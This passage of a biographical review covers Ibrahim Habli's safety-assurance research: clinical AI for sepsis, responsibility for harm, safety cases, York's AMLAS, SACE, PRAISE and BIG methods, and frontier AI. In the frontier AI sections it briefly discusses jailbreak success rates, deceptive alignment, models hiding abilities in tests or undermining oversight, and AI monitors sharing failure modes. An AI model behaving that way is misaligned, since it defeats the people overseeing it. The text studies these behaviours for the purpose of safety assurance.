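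Both studies used old records, so neither shows what happens when a doctor sees the advice. A later experiment, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, gave 86 intensive care doctors cases drawn from a set of 24 patients. The AI Clinician's suggestions clearly changed the doses they chose. Adding a simple explanation made no further difference, even though Jia and colleagues had counted such explanations among their safeguards.

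AI has made more progress in detecting sepsis than in treating it, though results are mixed. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study of an American warning system across more than 590,000 patient encounters. Hospital deaths were 3.3 percentage points lower when staff acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not, though wards too busy to respond in time may also differ in other ways. Another widely used system detected only a third of cases in independent testing. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* found that most evidence for AI-guided fluid treatment still came from past records.

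### Who answers for harm

If a doctor follows the AI Clinician's advice and the patient dies, it is not obvious who is to blame. In *Artificial intelligence in health care* (2020), Habli, Lawton and Zoe Porter, a philosopher at York, addressed the moral question and deliberately left the law aside. They started from the idea, which goes back to Aristotle, that people are morally responsible for an action only if they had control over it and understood what they were doing. Someone who lacked control or understanding has an excuse, unless the lack was due to their own recklessness or negligence.

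A doctor using the AI Clinician makes the final decision, but Habli and colleagues argue that AI still weakens both conditions because the program does part of the decision-making when it interprets the data. The doctor cannot change how it does this and often cannot see how it reached its answer. The program also lacks some of the information the doctor has. It may recommend more fluid for a patient who is visibly waterlogged, because nobody can electronically record the fluid lost through breath and skin. It may also rely on a strange blood result that a doctor would dismiss as a laboratory error.

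Leaving the final decision to the doctor therefore creates a dilemma. Doctors can work out their own answer every time, which makes the program of little use, or accept its advice blindly and lose both control and understanding. Habli and colleagues want any assessment of blame to include the developers and safety engineers. But they don't fully meet the two conditions either, because they can't foresee every patient the program will be used for. The researchers conclude that ideas of moral responsibility need to change, but don't say exactly how.

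The dilemma is real but somewhat overstated. A second opinion can be useful to doctors who already have a view, particularly when it differs from their own. Doctors also rely on laboratory tests they could not explain in detail, because others have checked how often those tests are wrong. Similar evidence about an AI system would give doctors a reasonable basis for deciding when to trust it. That evidence did not exist for the AI Clinician in 2020.

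In 2024, Lawton, Habli and others warned that doctors could become "liability sinks", absorbing the legal blame for software recommendations they could neither control nor properly understand. A court would ask whether the doctor had acted competently, while a claim against the software's maker could be much harder to win. In England, a patient harmed in an NHS hospital usually claims against the hospital trust, so the doctor seldom pays personally. But doctors can still face their professional regulator, and many find it deeply distressing to have harmed a patient.

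A 2025 white paper by researchers in York and Bradford argued that the greatest threat to AI in the NHS was its "off switch", because clinicians who find a tool burdensome, or fear for their careers, will stop using it. It recommended that AI tools give clinicians information rather than recommendations, at least until product liability law changes. A foundation set up by the Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims and so has an interest in where liability falls, funded the work. The line between information and advice is also hard to draw, since few doctors would ignore a screen that shows an 80% risk of death without a drug, even if it does not recommend the drug.

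The question remains unsettled in 2026. The legal change that February lets the NHS place safety duties directly on software suppliers, but it does not specify who compensates an injured patient. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review focused on American hospitals, found that the responsibilities of doctors, hospitals and suppliers were still poorly defined.

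### Do safety cases work?

Habli has also questioned safety cases, the method on which he has built his career. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2021), he and his York colleagues Alexander and Hawkins wrote that the evidence for the method's value is weak. The most thorough attempt to assess it, a 2017 study for NASA, relied on published papers and interviews with practitioners. Reports of large projects that had used safety cases were "little more than detailed anecdotes". The three researchers warned that the field risked "a crisis of legitimacy" without better evidence.

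They agreed that Leveson's warning about confirmation bias, the tendency to find the evidence one is looking for, was credible and deserved consideration. They rejected another common criticism, that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, as a false premise. That criticism is false as a general rule, but Habli's own NHS study had found that hospitals commonly analysed risks late and that some settled on a rating before justifying it.

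Their main reply was that weak evidence does not show that safety cases fail. Almost no safety method has good evidence behind it, because serious accidents are rare and companies seldom share data or pay for the same work to be done twice. It makes more sense to ask whether and when safety cases work better than the alternatives. This is fair, but it applies equally to the detailed rules that safety cases are supposed to improve on.

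Habli and colleagues proposed a research programme to find out how safety cases change what people do. Researchers would first watch engineers at work to learn what problems they have. They would then write down competing theories, including some in which a safety case does harm. A safety case might, for example, help engineers understand their system, or take up money that would have done more good elsewhere. Each study would shift researchers' confidence from one theory towards another.

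Their example compares three ways of assuring aircraft software: a safety case drawn in GSN, a detailed hazard log, and the documents required by the aviation guidance DO-178C. Researchers would use interviews, surveys and observation to see which gave engineers the best understanding of how the software could contribute to a hazard. They would then count safety incidents over five years of operation. Habli and colleagues suggest that a more rigorous argument might make little difference for wheel brakes, which engineers understand well, but might reduce incidents involving software that steers a pilotless aircraft along a taxiway.

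They admitted that such a study would be expensive and that industry might not pay for it. Case studies of real projects would be more practical. They also asked researchers to make clear when an example was only an illustration, since an illustration doesn't show how a method performs elsewhere. By that standard, Habli and Kelly's work on jet engine controllers was an illustration, and so was the sepsis safety case.

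Liberati, Martin and Lamé (2023), in *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?*, studied clinical teams in several hospitals. The teams struggled to use safety cases to show that they had reduced risks as far as was reasonable, partly because front-line staff did not have the power to fix many of the problems they found. A safety case can usefully show that a ward is understaffed, but the ward is no safer until someone provides the staff. Sujan and Habli (2023), in *Changing the patient safety mindset*, responded that safety cases would still be a valuable addition to patient safety work.

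Hawkins has addressed confirmation bias more directly. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), he asks engineers to look for ways in which a system may not be safe, which changes how they build the argument without adding another notation. Testing whether this reduces the bias would take the sort of research that he, Habli and Alexander had called for. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues still acknowledged in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) that people adopt safety cases because they seem sensible, not because anyone has shown conclusively that they work.

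## Leading AI safety research at York

While Habli was working with the NHS, York was planning a larger programme on the safety of robots and other machines that make their own decisions. A 2016 review for Lloyd's Register Foundation had found that the difficulty of assuring and regulating such machines was one of the biggest obstacles to benefiting from them. The University of York (2017) announced in November that the Foundation, which gets part of its money from the profits of the engineering company Lloyd's Register, had pledged £10 million and that the university had added £2 million. The money paid for the Assuring Autonomy International Programme (AAIP), which began in January 2018 and was initially funded for five years.

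In April 2024 the two partners launched the Centre for Assuring Autonomy as the AAIP's successor. The published funding totals no longer match. On its web page about the Centre, the university describes it as a £10 million partnership. The Foundation's page gives the same figure but also lists a £13.9 million grant for 2017 to 2028, a period that covers both the AAIP and the Centre. Neither partner says which years the £10 million covers or whether it includes the university's own money, so the cost of the Centre alone is unclear from these figures.

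McDermid directed the AAIP from the start and later directed the Centre. Habli was the AAIP's academic lead and then its research director, a title he kept when the Centre opened. Others deserve at least as much credit for much of the work, especially Richard Hawkins and Zoe Porter, who are lead authors on its three core methods.

### Three methods

AMLAS, which Hawkins wrote with Colin Paterson, Chiara Picardi, Yan Jia, Radu Calinescu and Habli, is for making a safety argument about a single machine learning component, such as the software that picks out pedestrians in a car's camera images. Engineers work through six stages. They establish what the component must do to keep the car safe, turn that into requirements for a model, choose the data, train the model, test it on separate data, and install it. At each stage they fill in part of the safety argument, and they may return to an earlier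 stage after a bad test result.

Turning the car's needs into requirements for a model is often the hardest step. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car that must identify pedestrians at a crossing from 50 metres away. A programmer cannot test a model against that directly, so the engineers might require that the box the model draws around each pedestrian be no more than 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would contain the person. The AMLAS argument assumes that the original requirement was right, so even a flawless argument about the model would not show that the car needed to identify pedestrians from 80 metres instead.

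*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole autonomous system in its surroundings and sets out a process with eight stages. Engineers describe the conditions in which the system may operate by itself, look for dangerous situations that its decisions could create, and set limits on its behaviour to prevent them. Hawkins, Matt Osborne, Mike Parsons, Mark Nicholson, McDermid and Habli issued the first version in July 2022, and Rob Alexander joined them for the revision.

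They also need a separate argument for what happens outside those conditions. A delivery robot approved only for dry pavements, for example, will one day meet ice. It has to detect that it is outside its limits, then stop safely or hand control to a person. SACE covers only the work done before a system goes into service, and it doesn't deal with the extra risks of several autonomous systems working together. It also takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given.

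PRAISE helps people argue about that definition and about ethical principles other than safety. In *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022), Porter, Habli, McDermid and Marten Kaas took four principles from medical ethics: justice, doing good, avoiding unjustified harm and respecting human autonomy. Transparency supports all four. They consider a system ethically acceptable if nobody it affects could reasonably object to its use.

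Their example is an imaginary robo-taxi service in a city centre. Suppose the taxis cause fewer injuries overall than human drivers, but cyclists face more danger than before and get no benefit. The lower total might be enough for an ordinary safety argument, but the PRAISE argument would fail because it requires that no group bear risk without any benefit. It is hard to decide which objections are reasonable, and people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about that. Porter and her co-authors present the pattern as an aid to human judgement and warn against applying it mechanically.

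### The BIG argument

In March 2025 the Centre published the Balanced, Integrated and Grounded (BIG) argument, which joins the three methods. Habli was the lead author, and his co-authors were Hawkins, Paterson, Philippa Ryan, Jia, Sujan and McDermid. The top level is an ethical argument based on PRAISE. It depends on one or more arguments about whole systems, based on SACE, which depend in turn on arguments about the AI models inside those systems. AMLAS covers models trained for one purpose.

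The new part covers general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Habli and colleagues redrew a 2024 proposal by Joshua Clymer and others, which offers developers four kinds of argument: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, that the model can be trusted to behave well, or that a credible AI adviser has judged it safe. If a company adapts a general-purpose model for a particular job, its safety case can include arguments about both the original model and the adapted one.

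The BIG paper uses a different example for almost every layer, including the sepsis model and a robot that helps people dress. A satellite system for detecting wildfires is the easiest to follow from one layer to the next, because its developers had already published much of the detail. *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2023) presents the safety case for the system's machine learning component. Habli was not one of the paper's four authors, two of whom worked for Craft Prospect, a company in Glasgow.

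In the design, eight small satellites photograph the ground and a neural network on board checks the images for fires. When it finds one, the satellite sends a short text alert to the ground. Thirty alerts would take 0.12 seconds to send, whereas thirty full images would take the whole eight minutes that a satellite is in range of the ground station.

The argument about the whole system starts from two hazards: the emergency services may miss a fire, or they may respond to one that does not exist. The engineers set four requirements to control these hazards and worked out what each meant for the model.

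| Requirement for the whole service | Requirement for the model |
|---|---|
| Locate a fire to within 200 metres | Mark no point 6 pixels (180 metres) or more outside the real fire |
| Detect 95% of the fires that the satellite photographs | Detect 95% of real fires above a set intensity |
| Raise no more false alarms than the existing NASA service, which averages 52 a month | Raise no more than 52 false alarms a month |
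| Tell the emergency services within three hours of a fire starting | None, because this depends mainly on orbits and communications |

The engineers then derived requirements for the data, such as that the images cover different seasons, land types, amounts of cloud and sizes of fire. Most of the images came from South America in 2018, although the satellites were meant to watch Oregon. An early version of the model missed large areas of fire, so the team cut the images into smaller tiles that were more like what the satellites would see. In a test on 1,000 tiles, the final model missed fires in eight and raised no false alarms. It also did well on 1,428 tiles from Oregon, which the team checked by eye.

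The written argument makes it easy to find weak points in this evidence. The team reported that the model had found 99.2% of fires, but they divided the eight misses by all 1,000 tiles, including those with no fire to miss. The model would still meet the 95% target if at least 160 of the tiles contained fires. The limit on false alarms is more doubtful. The figure of 52 a month is for the whole United States, so it is a lenient limit for one state. The two tests together also covered fewer tiles than the satellite would photograph in two frames, which take it about ten seconds, and that is far too few to show how many false alarms the model would raise in a month. AMLAS also requires a separate set of test data, chosen by people outside the development work to expose failures.

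Another problem becomes clear only when one compares the argument about the model with the argument about the system. The model is not meant to cover the night, yet the service must report a fire within three hours of its starting. The safety case for the whole system would therefore have to explain who detects a fire that starts at midnight. Habli and his co-authors did not extend the example to ethics, but an ethical argument would have to consider whether the fires that the system misses tend to threaten the same communities.

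### Frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Their developers usually test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call this "upstream" safety. "Downstream" safety concerns a particular product in use, and they argue that judging the risk of harm properly requires it. For instance, a humanoid robot in a care home would need to limit its force when touching frail people, while in a factory the priority for the same robot might be a reliable way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance.

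This affects how they read test results. Attempts to trick a frontier model into ignoring its safeguards may succeed tens of percent of the time, whereas safety engineers sometimes aim for fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. McDermid and his co-authors point out that the importance of this gap depends on what the model is for. A trick that makes a model write a rude poem matters less than one that makes it change a ship's course.

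They also suggest how older safety methods could help. Engineers worry about common mode failures, in which two supposedly independent safeguards fail in the same way at the same time. If a developer uses one AI model to check another and the two learned from the same data, both may miss the same problems. This is a serious objection to relying on an AI adviser's judgment that a model is safe.

Another suggestion is to adapt HAZOP, a method in which engineers use prompts such as "too much" or "not provided" to imagine how a process could go wrong. Research on general-purpose models could supply new prompts. For example, models often do worse when conditions differ from their training data, so engineers working on a self-driving car would ask whether French and German road signs differ enough to cause an unsafe manoeuvre. McDermid, Jia and Habli describe this idea as speculative.

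Habli has since criticised the safety cases that frontier AI researchers are developing. He wrote *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) with Shaun Feakins, a researcher at SAINTS, and Phillip Morgan of York's law school. They object that these safety cases concentrate on the moment of release. In their view, showing that tests found nothing wrong with a model is only part of a safety case. Aircraft makers also have to justify the design decisions they made years before the first test flight. For AI, the argument should start with choices about training data and methods, and continue until the developer withdraws the model.

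Their own example deals with two dangers. A model could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or it could be deceptively aligned, appearing to share its developers' aims while pursuing different ones. For weapons, they accept that developers cannot remove all the relevant knowledge from such large training sets. Developers therefore train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add further protection because that training is imperfect, and record who has accepted the remaining risk.

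Feakins and colleagues recognise a problem with this last step. Engineers usually estimate risk by combining the probability of harm with its severity, but if a model might cause human extinction, the severity seems infinite and even a tiny probability looks unacceptable. Feakins and colleagues propose using the British rule that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. That doesn't resolve the difficulty, because anyone who decides that another precaution would cost too much still has to judge how much risk it would remove and what that reduction is worth.

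Habli's papers also differ on "risk cases". Clymer and others had proposed that a red team, which looks for ways a system can fail, should write one against the developer's safety case. In 2025 McDermid, Jia and Habli thought this might have considerable merit. A year later, Feakins, Habli and Morgan criticised the same proposal because the Ministry of Defence had rejected risk cases, which their inventors had meant as a replacement for safety cases. Neither fact shows that the idea would fail for AI, and it seems worth trying because people who write safety cases tend to find the evidence they want.

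There is a good argument for starting with capabilities. A developer has to decide whether to train and release a model before anyone knows all the ways people will use it, and someone who steals a copy will not respect the conditions in its safety case. If skilled testers try hard and still cannot get a model to help with a biological weapon, that gives some reassurance about every setting in which it might be used. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, began a research programme on safety cases in 2024, and its researchers have drafted an argument of this kind for cyberattacks. But the Institute also says that frontier safety cases should cover more than the technical system, so it is closer to Habli's view than the dispute might suggest.

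In the BIG paper, Habli and his co-authors concede part of the argument too, calling the work on large-scale risks from frontier models "significant and essential". They accept that some behaviour, such as hiding abilities during tests or undermining human oversight, is worrying wherever a model is used. They want developers to rule out such behaviour with high confidence, but not to call the model safe until they know the setting in which it will be used.

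The disagreement is partly about what "safe" means, but it has practical consequences. The argument that a model is unable to do harm gets weaker as models improve, so developers have to rely more on controls. How well those controls work depends on who is using the model and for what, which supports Habli's insistence on context. Capability tests are still essential before release, however. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy has begun to apply his approach to fully autonomous cars. In April 2025 it announced funding to study how frontier AI could be used safely in them, according to its news page.

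### SAINTS

Habli says in the University of York's *Ibrahim Habli* that he had the idea for what became SAINTS more than a decade before it opened. He has long believed that people cannot solve practical problems by working only within their own discipline. The government agreed to fund the centre in November 2023, when York was one of 16 universities to win money for doctoral training in AI. The first students started in the 2024–25 academic year. SAINTS involves five academic departments and more than 36 partners from industry, policy and regulation. Habli's paper with Feakins and Morgan, which combines engineering and law, is an early example of the research he wanted the centre to produce.

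The centre's full name refers to "lifelong safety assurance", or assurance throughout a system's life. When the funding was announced, Habli said that methods for dealing with safety already existed and "we don't need to reinvent the wheel", according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Doctoral training centre for next generation of safe AI experts*. He makes the same case in more detail in his later work on frontier AI.

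In 2026 Habli argued that AI safety also needs researchers from a wider range of backgrounds. He thinks a research community that resembles the people it serves will ask better questions, gather better evidence and give the public more reason to trust its advice. He is convincing about the questions, since people tend to notice hazards that they or their families might face. Diversity is a less certain reason for trust, because a diverse team can still be wrong and others will need to check its evidence.

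### Who uses the work

The AAIP spent much of its money on demonstrator projects, which tried out safety methods on real systems. When it launched in July 2018, it offered up to ten projects between £100,000 and £500,000 each, according to the Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *York hosts the launch of major autonomous programme* (2018). The AAIP and the Centre eventually completed 26, for a total of more than £5.5 million. They covered fields including shipping, space and healthcare, and the wildfire satellite was one of them. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA) publishes Demonstrator Project Review* calls them "instrumental" in helping organisations make decisions based on evidence. The Foundation paid for the programme and its partners wrote the review, so the assessment is not independent.

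Other groups have used the methods. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a system that brakes automatically for pedestrians, and describes the 34 pieces of safety evidence that the process produces. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) presents a method for trains still at the concept stage, and describes it as "highly influenced" by SACE. In April 2026 Rajiv Murali, a product safety engineer at the defence company Thales, gave a talk titled *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications*, on aligning the assurance of naval camera systems with AMLAS.

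By 2023 people had also downloaded the AMLAS guidance more than 1,000 times. The downloads don't show that anyone followed the guidance, and the examples from cars, trains and ships show only that engineers outside York found the methods worth adapting. Testing whether the methods make systems safer would require the kind of comparison that Habli, Alexander and Hawkins proposed in 2021.
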